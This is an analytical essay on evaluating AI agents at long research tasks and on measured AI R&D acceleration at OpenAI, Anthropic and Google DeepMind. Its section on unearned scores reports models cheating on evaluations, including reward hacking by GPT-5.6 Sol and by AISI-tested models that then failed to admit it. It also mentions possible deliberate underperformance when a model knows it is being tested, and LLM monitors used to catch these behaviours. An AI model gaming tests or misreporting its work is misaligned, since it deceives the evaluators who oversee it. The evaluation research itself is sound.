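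Models are clearly improving at parts of this work, and Owen and Bye say that recent models score far better on their task than models would have a year ago. It is much less clear how fast models are improving at open-ended research. According to Newsroom America, METR's Matt Putz expects trends on tasks without automatic scoring to remain hard to establish.

### Judgment, creativity or early commitment

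Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about why the agents failed. Some think the agents lacked judgment and didn't see how weak their work was. Others think the agents saw the problem but lacked the creativity to come up with anything better. A third view is epistemic lock-in, in which an agent reaches a conclusion early and later evidence no longer changes it, even though the same model could have found a better approach by starting afresh.

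An experiment could help separate these explanations. Researchers could copy the TabPFN agent at hour 14, after it had rejected its six approaches, and tell the copy that an expert considers the negative result unpublishable. If the copy then found a good approach, the original probably lacked judgment. They could also give a new agent the question and a list of what had failed, without the first agent's reasoning. If the new agent succeeded, lock-in would be the more likely cause. If both failed in many such trials, the model probably lacked the necessary ideas or the skill to make them work.

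The existing evidence is mixed. The agents' first hypotheses resembled the experts', which suggests that they don't lack creativity in general, but thinking of a first approach may be easier than finding another once the obvious ones have failed. The agents didn't lack information either, because the referees told them about most of the serious flaws. The reviews listed those flaws beside many small ones and usually ended in "Weak Reject", which made the papers sound closer to acceptance than they were, but an agent with good judgment would have known which criticisms mattered.

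Different models may fail for different reasons. Lock-in fits the Opus runs best, and it resembles DeepSeek's behavior on the cryptographic task, where a copy without memory returned to an algorithm that the original had wrongly rejected. It doesn't fit GPT-5.6 Sol's run, where the agent kept changing hypotheses until the money was nearly gone. It also can't explain why agents in InnovationEval fell short when they had the right method available.

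The cause matters because the remedies differ. A harness could counter lock-in with little extra work by handing the question to a fresh agent every day or so and comparing the results. Better judgment or creativity would probably require training, which needs a reliable way to tell good research from bad. Kirgis and colleagues see some promise in AI reviewers here, since the agents' referee never recommended acceptance. But both papers deserved rejection, so a program that rejects everything would have done just as well. Giving the referee the original authors' papers too would show whether it can recognize good work. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which rated the early drafts favorably, is less promising. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) concludes that it "cannot be trusted in isolation".

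## Cost, sample size and scoring errors in long tests

The shadow evaluations covered two research questions, and InnovationEval covered one. Tests this long are rare partly because they are expensive. Even with enough money, a week-long run yields a single result, someone has to check that the agent achieved it legitimately, and the model may be out of date by the time the study is published.

### The price of agents and experts

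Kirgis and colleagues gave each agent $3,000 for model use, plus GPU credits. The two Opus agents spent less than half of the $3,000, but the GPT-5.6 Sol agent spent all of it, so anyone planning such a run should budget for the full amount.

Shorter tests also become expensive when there are many runs. *Beyond Final Scores* spent about $100,000 on model use, although none of its tasks allowed more than 12 hours. At list prices, the average attempt cost $89.90 with Claude Opus 4.7 and $3.90 with LongCat-2.0. A full pass through *ResearchGym* is much cheaper, at roughly $300 for model use and $360 for GPU time.

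Human experts cost more than agents. Jaffe and Sherburn paid their experts $119 an hour. Including computing, an expert's attempt cost $9,123 on average, compared with $282 for one by Claude Opus 5.5. At that hourly rate, $9,123 buys at most 77 hours of an expert's time, or about two working weeks, and a month of 160 hours costs $19,040. With two experts per task, the minimum in TasteVal, a benchmark of three month-long tasks would need about $114,000 in wages, which is more than the entire model bill for *Beyond Final Scores*.

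To measure human ability, a baseline needs experts who work without much help from AI. Participants in RE-Bench had access to AI tools, and Kwa and colleagues warn that the human scores may be too high as a result. Jaffe and Sherburn restricted such help, but a restriction would be harder to enforce over a month.

METR's tasks are self-contained, but most human work that takes months involves other people. METR points out that this makes the meaning of a three-year horizon unclear, because the AI might need a manager's usual feedback throughout the project or none at all. A test could include a human supervisor, but an hour of supervision a day for 20 working days would add $2,380 per run at the same hourly rate, and some supervisors would help more than others.

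### What a few runs can show

Neither Opus agent in the shadow evaluations produced an acceptable paper. If an agent succeeded 78% of the time, it would still fail twice in a row about 5% of the time (0.22²). Two failures are therefore compatible with a true success rate of up to 78%, at the usual 95% confidence level. For n runs without a success, the upper bound is:

highest compatible success rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

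| Runs without a success | Highest compatible success rate | Model use at $3,000 per run |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78% | $6,000 |
| 5 | 45% | $15,000 |
| 10 | 26% | $30,000 |
| 29 | 9.8% | $87,000 |
| 59 | 5.0% | $177,000 |

Bringing the bound under 10% takes 29 failures and about $87,000, excluding the cost of GPUs and grading. Grading may be the harder part, because each review takes an expert days, according to Kirgis and colleagues.

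The formula assumes that the runs are independent and have the same chance of success. The two shadow runs were not alike, because they dealt with different questions. Repeating the TabPFN question 29 times would produce a bound for that question only. A bound for research questions in general would require 29 questions drawn at random from a larger collection, and each question's authors would have to be willing to wait before publishing.

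The formula also treats all failures alike. Scores of 1 and 2 out of 6 are far from acceptance, so the reviews make a success rate near 78% much less plausible than the count alone does. But they can't show whether the true rate is 2% or 15%, a difference that matters a great deal to a company that can afford to run a hundred agents.

Comparing two models takes even more runs. Suppose one succeeds 20% of the time and the other 40%. Researchers need about 80 runs of each model to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual significance level. At $3,000 per run, the comparison would cost about $480,000.

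It also matters whether researchers spend their money on more runs or on more tasks. If an agent's scores vary from task to task and from run to run, the standard error of its average score is:

standard error = √(task variance ÷ T + run variance ÷ (T × n))

Suppose the standard deviation of scores is 0.3 between tasks and 0.1 between runs of the same task. With eight tasks and six runs of each, as in TasteVal, the mean score has a standard error of 0.107. Doubling the runs to twelve per task barely changes it, but spreading the same 48 runs over sixteen tasks, with three runs each, lowers it to 0.076. New tasks are expensive, though. Jaffe and Sherburn spent about 30 hours designing and building each of theirs, and two expert attempts add about $18,000.

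METR's time horizon uses many more tasks, but few of them are long. *How to game the METR plot*, a critical blog post, notes that the best models of 2025 had horizons of one to four hours, a range in which METR had only 14 tasks, and argues that one or two more successes there could raise a model's horizon significantly. The post's suggestion that the exponential trend follows almost automatically from METR's choice of curve is less convincing. A METR researcher replied that other curves also give an exponential trend, and a reader who estimated each horizon only from tasks of similar length got wider intervals but much the same trend.

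Adding more long tasks reduces the uncertainty. When METR more than doubled the number of tasks of eight hours or more in January, the upper end of Claude Opus 4.5's confidence interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. The new collection still has only five tasks that take 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder.

### Scores that agents didn't earn

Agents sometimes raise their score without doing the task, by exploiting a flaw in the test or breaking its rules. Evaluators call this cheating or reward hacking. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for it in its cybersecurity tests, and its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model examined attempted to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts the rate for GPT-5.4 at 14.1%. More capable models didn't consistently cheat more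 or less than less capable ones, and AISI suspects that the details of a model's training matter more than its ability.

Asking an agent what it did is not a reliable check. In AISI's experiments, models often failed to admit their actions and called them wrong less than half of the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the actions either. AISI therefore has a language model read the full record of each run and flag suspicious actions. AISI tested this monitor on examples that people had already found, to estimate how many cases it misses. AISI still treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds, and has people read the transcripts before it publishes any capability result.

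METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag runs, then several people review the flagged runs and decide their scores. The roughly 1,000 runs used to estimate a time horizon could in theory finish in a day, but with repairs, restarts and reviews, they take at least one to two weeks. Longer runs also produce longer logs, and nine people worked on the log analysis for the shadow evaluations.

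Evaluators who find cheating have to decide how to score it. Suppose an agent honestly passes four of ten tasks, honestly fails four and cheats on two. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if it counts as success, and 50% if the evaluators drop those two tasks. None of these is clearly right, because the agent might have passed the two tasks without cheating.

For GPT-5.6 Sol, this decision changed the result enormously. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than for any public model it had tested in the same harness, and calculated the time horizon in three ways:

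| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

Leaving out the affected runs removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval in the second row is so wide. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It instead used other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

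Reporting only the best of several runs raises the share of exploited scores. If 5% of runs contain an exploited score and such scores always rank highest, 14% of best-of-three results will be exploited (1 − 0.95³). The 16 exploited solutions in *Beyond Final Scores* were all best-of-three results, so their share of 6.3% may well exceed the rate for individual runs. GPT-5.5 produced eight of the 16, which made up 22% of its own best solutions.

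Scores can be easier to correct when a task accepts many submissions. When Jaffe and Sherburn confirmed that a submission broke the rules, they discarded it and used the best valid one from the same run. Their auditor flagged none of the final submissions from the four leading models. Jaffe and Sherburn think careful instructions and task design helped, and METR believes the wording of a task affects how often models cheat.

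Scores can also be wrong when the agent has followed every rule. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes an agent whose code often passed all the automatic tests on real software tasks but very rarely passed a manual review. Broken tasks can make scores too low. If 2% of a benchmark's tasks are broken, even a perfect agent can't score above 98%, and METR notes that the agent's measured 99% time horizon would be zero.

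METR removed 15 tasks and changed 53 others in January, generally because the instructions were confusing, the task was easy to cheat on or the scoring had errors. It also added 73 tasks. These changes lowered the horizon of one version of GPT-4 by 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. METR attributes such shifts mainly to the new mix of tasks and to random variation, so the shifts don't measure the effect of the scoring errors alone.

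### Known answers, weak harnesses and replaced models

Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes the answer to a task, or something close to it. It probably affected InnovationEval, where GPT-6 Astra came first by rebuilding part of the published method. Astra is also a stronger model than those tested before, so the result doesn't show how much of its lead came from contamination.

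Training can also distort test results without revealing any answers. *How to game the METR plot* notes that descriptions of many of METR's tasks are public, and that a company could train its models on similar work, perhaps without meaning to influence the test. The training would make the models better at such tasks, but their time horizons would overstate their ability at other work.

The opposite problem is under-elicitation, in which a poor harness or the wrong settings hide what a model can do. *Beyond Final Scores* tested how much a better harness could add by having Claude Opus 4.8 revise LongCat-2.0's harness over four rounds, using three software tasks. LongCat's average score rose by 0.12 on those tasks and by 0.06 on other software tasks. GPT-5.5 gained 0.03 with the same harness. The new harness made no clear difference on other kinds of task, so a harness tuned on one kind of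 work may still hide ability in another.

This kind of tuning is much harder for long tasks. Four rounds with one shadow run each would take 24 days and cost up to $12,000 before the real test began. In two pilot runs by Kirgis and colleagues, Opus 4.8 worked without extended reasoning and produced papers so poor that the team didn't send them to the graders. Testing only with those settings would have understated the model's ability, although the later runs had many of the same weaknesses.

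Even a small intervention can make results hard to compare. Kirgis and colleagues mention a note on PostTrainBench's leaderboard that, in GPT-5.5's run, someone told the agent to continue whenever it stopped early. This is a reasonable way to find out what the model can do in ten hours, but the score no longer measures whether it would use those hours without being prompted.

A model that knows it is being tested may also behave differently, for example by following the rules more carefully or deliberately doing badly. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment but didn't measure whether this changed the horizon. A year earlier, an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning had helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. Kirgis and colleagues told their agents about the evaluation. They argue that hiding it from capable models is increasingly infeasible,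 and that openness let them explain the exact grading criteria. Measuring the effect would require running the same tasks with and without this information. With six-day runs, that could easily cost as much as comparing two models.

Finally, models change too quickly for long studies to keep up. When METR revised its tasks, it retested only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, partly because some were no longer publicly available. The models in *Beyond Final Scores* were generally their developers' newest when the study began, but Anthropic had replaced Opus 4.7 before the paper was published in August. If the efficiency that TasteVal measures keeps doubling every three months, a study published six months after testing will describe models a quarter as efficient as those available at publication.

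### What the remedies give up

Researchers have several ways to make long tests cheaper or more trustworthy, each with a drawback:

| Remedy | Main benefit | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden test scores | Reveal improvements that hold only on visible data | Questions that have no fixed score |
| Unpublished questions | Keep the answer out of training data | Reuse with later models, and outside checks |
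| Partial credit at milestones | Gets more information from failed runs | Freedom to take an unexpected route |
| Starting from a half-finished project | Tests later decisions at lower cost | Evidence about the early choices |
| Estimating human time | Saves months of experts' wages | A measured human baseline |

A hidden score, as in AutoResearchExam, guards against overfitting and lucky results. It doesn't help if a flaw in the scorer affects both the visible and hidden scores, so evaluators still have to read the run records.

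Unpublished questions protect against contamination only until the answer comes out. The Personas paper appeared in July, after the shadow run, so a model trained since then may have read it. Testing that model on a different question would avoid this, but then nobody could tell whether a better result came from a better model or an easier question. Researchers could instead run several models on the same question before publication, if they can pay for all the runs at once. Secrecy also makes a study harder to check. Kirgis and colleagues held back the detailed logs for the TabPFN question because the original paper wasn't yet public, and Jaffe and Sherburn don't release their tasks.

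Partial credit is useful when complete success is rare. In *ResearchGym*, GPT-5 beat the strongest older method in one of 15 runs but completed 26.5% of the smaller tasks. Two weak agents could easily tie on how often they beat the older method but differ in how many smaller tasks they complete. However, the 39 smaller tasks came from only five papers, so they provide much less evidence than 39 separate projects would. Milestones can also reward the wrong work, as one based on average prediction error would have in the sparse-attention project.

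Starting from a half-finished project saves the most time. If a six-day run costs $3,000 and spending is even, researchers can repeat the last day six times for the price of one full run. *Beyond Final Scores* used this approach to study memory. However, every repeat starts from the same early decisions, so researchers can't tell how often an agent would have reached that point by itself. An agent that takes over someone else's project also has to understand it first.

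Human completion times for long tasks are already usually estimated rather than measured. In METR's January collection, only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had measured times. Timing four people on each of the other 26 would have taken at least 832 hours, or about $99,000 at TasteVal's hourly rate. A large organization could afford that, but timing four people on each of 26 month-long tasks would cost about $2 million.

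Unpublished questions and half-finished projects could work well together in tests of open-ended research. The sparse-attention researcher could give an agent her code, logs and trained model from the end of week four, when the average error looked fine but the model kept missing details in long documents. The agent would have two days to decide what to do next and try it. Because she would already have paid for the nine-day run, twenty agents could start from it at little extra cost. She could then compare their decisions with her own before publishing the answer.

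## How agents perform on research inside AI companies

Researchers at AI companies now hand parts of their projects to agents every day. Records of this work are a useful check on benchmarks because nobody designed the tasks to be easy to score. A researcher might want a bug fixed or a training run watched, and the agent has to work with the company's existing code and machines. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that such data is badly needed. Benchmark scores have risen fast, but it is unclear how much more productive this makes researchers, and most benchmarks test software engineering rather than coming up with ideas and choosing among them.

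However, company records lack the controls of a benchmark, which gives every model the same tasks. People at a company decide what to delegate to agents, and they change their habits as they learn what agents are good at.

Suppose an agent finishes 60% of routine tasks and 10% of difficult ones. If 26% of the tasks that researchers delegate are routine, its overall success rate is 23%. If they learn to delegate mostly routine work and the routine share rises to 72%, the same agent's success rate doubles to 46%. A change in the mix of tasks can also hide an improvement. If a new model does 15 points better on both kinds of task, but researchers respond by giving it harder work and the routine share falls to 42%, the success rate stays at 46%.

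### Delegated tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) explains how the company calculates success rates for its researchers' coding agents. An AI classifier judges whether each task the researchers gave the agents succeeded. OpenAI groups the tasks by the estimated time a person would need and leaves out those whose outcome is uncertain.

Leaving out uncertain cases can change the success rate a lot. If 28 tasks out of 100 clearly succeed, 32 clearly fail and 40 are uncertain, the reported rate is 47% (28 of 60), but the true rate could be anywhere from 28% to 68%. Research questions are probably more common among the uncertain cases, because an explanation of a strange result can stay in doubt for weeks, while a repaired script can be checked by running it.

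OpenAI updated its method for a second report in November, *The jagged frontier*. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the new estimates of how often agents finished without human help:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, so the rise doesn't measure the models' improvement alone. Grouping tasks by length doesn't solve this, because a three-hour task can be routine or difficult. But models improved a great deal on fixed tasks during the same months, so a change in delegation is unlikely to explain the whole rise.

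The October rates are far lower than time horizons suggest. Faisal reported that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks in METR's collection that take a person about a work week. At OpenAI, agents finished fewer than half of the tasks that take two to four hours. Part of this roughly tenfold gap may come from the definition of success. If a researcher steps in after ten minutes to save time, the task counts as needing help, even if the agent could have finished it alone. Some agents may also have run on older or cheaper models. But the gap is so large that messy code, vague instructions and missing context probably account for much of it, which supports Naam's argument that horizons in real work are much shorter.

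The trend matches METR's more closely. In October, agents did better on four- to eight-hour tasks than they had in March on two- to four-hour tasks.

### The "research intern"

In its September report, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of building an automated research intern. It defines this as a system that can carry out "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI wants a full automated researcher by March 2028.

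Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objects that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and graded the result. The definition also allows a lot of human help. In the six months before the report, people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

The October figures allow a rough estimate of how often agents would finish longer tasks alone. Between the two groups, doubling the task length multiplied the odds of success by about 0.63. If that continued, agents would finish about 25% of tasks that take 8 to 16 hours and 18% of tasks that take 16 to 32 hours, or two to four working days. The estimate extrapolates from only two data points, but it is consistent with a system that sometimes completes work of that length and usually needs direction.

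### Good monitors, weaker engineers

Agents' success varied even more by type of work than by task length. According to EconoTimes, from August 1 to October 18 they succeeded without help at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but at only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for inference and serving (running trained models for users).

Monitoring probably suits agents because many problems show up as a worsening metric, which an agent can watch all night. Serving code has to work with the rest of a large system, and a fault may appear only under heavy use. Claude Opus 4.6 did much better at speeding up AutoLab's attention program, but that program was self-contained, and a script measured every change. If serving tasks are also longer on average, length explains some of the difference.

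The researchers' views were mixed. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that they criticized the agents' research judgment and complained about "AI slop", a common term for careless output that looks finished. OpenAI had sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, and the researchers credited those to people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, they said Codex had helped generate key insights about pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would remain better than agents at coming up with ideas.

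Researchers still find the agents useful. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount to keep frontier agents for three months. That trade was hypothetical, but researchers also use the agents heavily. In October, each researcher's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per day. At list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. These usage figures measure activity, so they also include unproductive work, such as an agent repeating a failed experiment all night.

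A success rate below one half can still save time. Suppose a researcher has a three-hour task and does it herself whenever the agent fails. If writing the instructions and checking the result take 20 minutes, she spends just under two hours on average:

⅓ + 0.54 × 3 = 1.95 hours

She saves time as long as instructions and checking take less than 83 minutes (0.46 × 3 hours). Slop takes longer to check, and if she needs two hours to find out whether the agent's analysis is sound, she would have been faster without the agent. If she misses an error, she may build on it for days, as the sparse-attention researcher did with her bug.

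### Twice the earlier pace at Anthropic

Success rates on single tasks don't show whether a company is progressing faster. METR investigated this at Anthropic between August and October. Its team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, interviewed around 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but received free use of Anthropic's models for the work.

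METR presented its findings on November 5 in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025, this index has grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

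Unreleased models affect the result. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone would also fit a single jump with Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors. Mowshowitz adds that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

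METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. On a simple reading, without AI's contribution, progress would be about 1.2 times as fast as before instead of twice as fast. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

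Outsiders can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to keep it from helping competitors. METR also writes that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The public evidence is much stronger for an acceleration than for any particular cause of it.

Anthropic's own estimates were close to METR's. In August, it publicly reported that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) says the private version of that report put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. The exact number matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of progress that is plausibly due to AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it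 plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold by mid-July.

The assessment has the same limits as benchmarks, though, because the index consists of them. It shows that Anthropic's models are improving faster at tasks with clear answers, but the pace on open-ended work could be different.

### A different result at Google DeepMind

In October, Google DeepMind reported that its progress had not sped up significantly, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, although AI wrote most of its production code. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organizational investment.

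Weeks later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. The News International reported the interview in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two statements can both be true. If improvements get harder to find, a lab may need more and more help from AI to keep the same pace. The gains may also have come after the period the October report covers. An interview is weaker evidence than an index measured over time, so for now the case for a speed-up is much weaker at Google DeepMind than at Anthropic.

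The companies also publish different measures of how much agents do on their own:

| Company | Measure | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Delegated tasks of 2 to 4 hours finished without help | 46% (October) |
| Anthropic | AI research and development work led by Claude | 26% (August) |
| Google DeepMind | Code changes that needed no human steering or contribution | About 12% (October) |

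The two companies' percentages measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the companies. OpenAI counts only work that someone chose to give to an agent. If its researchers delegated half of their work and agents finished 46% of that half, agents would have finished 23% of all the work. Anthropic weights tasks by how long they would take people, relies partly on Claude's own ratings, and counts work as led by Claude even when a person supervises it. The Rundown AI reports that Anthropic's figure was under 1% in February, so the change since then is more informative than the current level.

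### Where the remaining time goes

A company can speed up its research even if its agents would fail a shadow evaluation, because its researchers don't ask them to run whole projects. OpenAI wrote in September that people still set its priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale systems up. High-level planning made up a minimal share of its agents' output. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that in November the company still described people as "central to AI development". Likewise, the sparse-attention researcher could have left the coding, debugging and evaluation scripts to agents and still been the one who noticed that the layers were worth studying.

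This division of labor also limits the gain, because the steps that agents don't speed up take as long as before. If agents make a share p of the work s times as fast, the whole project speeds up by:

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

Suppose a project takes 40 days, of which a researcher spends 24 on coding and analysis, 10 waiting for training runs and 6 choosing questions and judging results. Agents that make the coding and analysis ten times as fast reduce those 24 days to 2.4 and the whole project to 18.4, which makes it 2.2 times as fast. If agents did the coding and analysis instantly, the project would still take 16 days, which is 2.5 times as fast.

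O'Shei (2026), in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, argues that Anthropic's engineers can now write and debug an experiment in hours instead of days, but still need machines, power and clean data to find out whether the idea works. OpenAI expects its researchers to spend more of their time on the tasks that are hardest to automate.

Checking can also become a bottleneck. On October 6, OpenAI released mathematical results from an internal model. The next day, it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. Errors in experimental research usually take much longer to find.

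However, the calculation assumes that the researcher waits idly for each run. If she works on other projects in the meantime, each project takes 30 days of her own time without agents and 8.4 with them, so she can complete 3.6 times as many. She also needs 3.6 times as much computing power for training runs, so hardware becomes the scarce resource instead of her time. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop Anthropic from accelerating further over the next year, though Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks.

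### How much faster must the researchers be?

One can also use the same reasoning to infer the speed of a company's researchers from its progress. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers' labor much more than twofold.

AI models improve through better methods and more computing power for training. If each normally provides half of the progress and training compute keeps growing at the same rate, methods have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double (0.5 + 1.5 = 2). If methods normally provide two-thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it.

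Finding better methods in turn takes both labor and compute for experiments. A simple model multiplies them:

rate of improvement = labor^a × compute^(1 − a)

With a labor exponent of a = 0.5 and no additional compute, labor has to grow fourfold to double the rate of progress and ninefold to triple it. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra puts the current speed-up in labor at perhaps tenfold, but stresses that this figure is very uncertain.

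Anthropic's employees informally report about a twelvefold speed-up, but this is weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic survey about model use provided little evidence about risk, because the sample was small, because of how the survey was framed, and because such questions are generally hard to answer accurately. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked what question the staff had answered and how long they had spent on it.

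The assumption about compute is also open to dispute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers work faster has good reason to buy them more compute for experiments. METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule this out, since experiments are a separate use. Tadepalli uses a = 0.55 and concludes that AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. In this model, if labor and compute grow by the same factor, labor contributes 55% of the gain, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%. A reader could reply that AI also caused the rest indirectly, by making the extra experiments worth running. The distinction matters for forecasts because a company can copy agents more easily than it can build data centers.

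The multiplication model and the 40-day project imply similar research speedups for today's agents but very different ones for much faster agents. With a = 0.5, making labor 10 times as fast makes research 3.2 times as fast in the model, compared with 2.2 times in the project. Making labor 100 times as fast raises those speedups to 10 times in the model and 2.5 times in the project. A doubling of progress at one company isn't enough to show which is more accurate.

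### The tasks that benchmarks miss

Seeing which steps remain requires a list of them. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (June 2026) proposed one with more than sixty tasks in six categories. O\*NET is a database of the tasks in about 1,000 American jobs, but its entries are too broad for this purpose. For example, one of a computer scientist's tasks is to analyse problems and develop solutions "involving computer hardware and software".

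Epoch AI rates each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where it works with little or no human involvement. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction, and at level 4 it does most of the task from a general request while a person supervises. Anthropic's definition of work led by Claude closely matches level 4. Epoch AI calls its ratings quite subjective.

Set against the six categories, the tests in use cover the work very unevenly:

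| Category | Tests that cover part of it | Work with little or no testing |
|---|---|---|
| Decide what to work on | TASTE | Dividing staff and computing power among projects, ending a weak one |
| Design ideas and plans | TasteVal, InnovationEval | Engineering plans for large shared systems |
| Build code and datasets | RE-Bench, AutoLab, PostTrainBench | Changes that have to fit a company's whole codebase |
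| Run training, hardware and services | PostTrainBench, Infrathon | Watching week-long runs, keeping a large cluster healthy |
| Analyze results | PaperBench, shadow evaluations | Learning from how a deployed model behaves |
| Communicate | Shadow evaluations | Feedback to colleagues, status reports |

Agents can do well at work that is poorly tested. OpenAI's agents did very well at monitoring long training runs, which is hard to put into a benchmark. The testing gap in the first row is more serious. Epoch AI contrasts fine-tuning a small model with coordinating five projects at once, in a million lines of code and without a clear criterion for success. Choosing between two written proposals, as in TASTE, covers very little of the second kind of work. Company records can't fill this gap yet either, because researchers rarely hand such decisions to agents.
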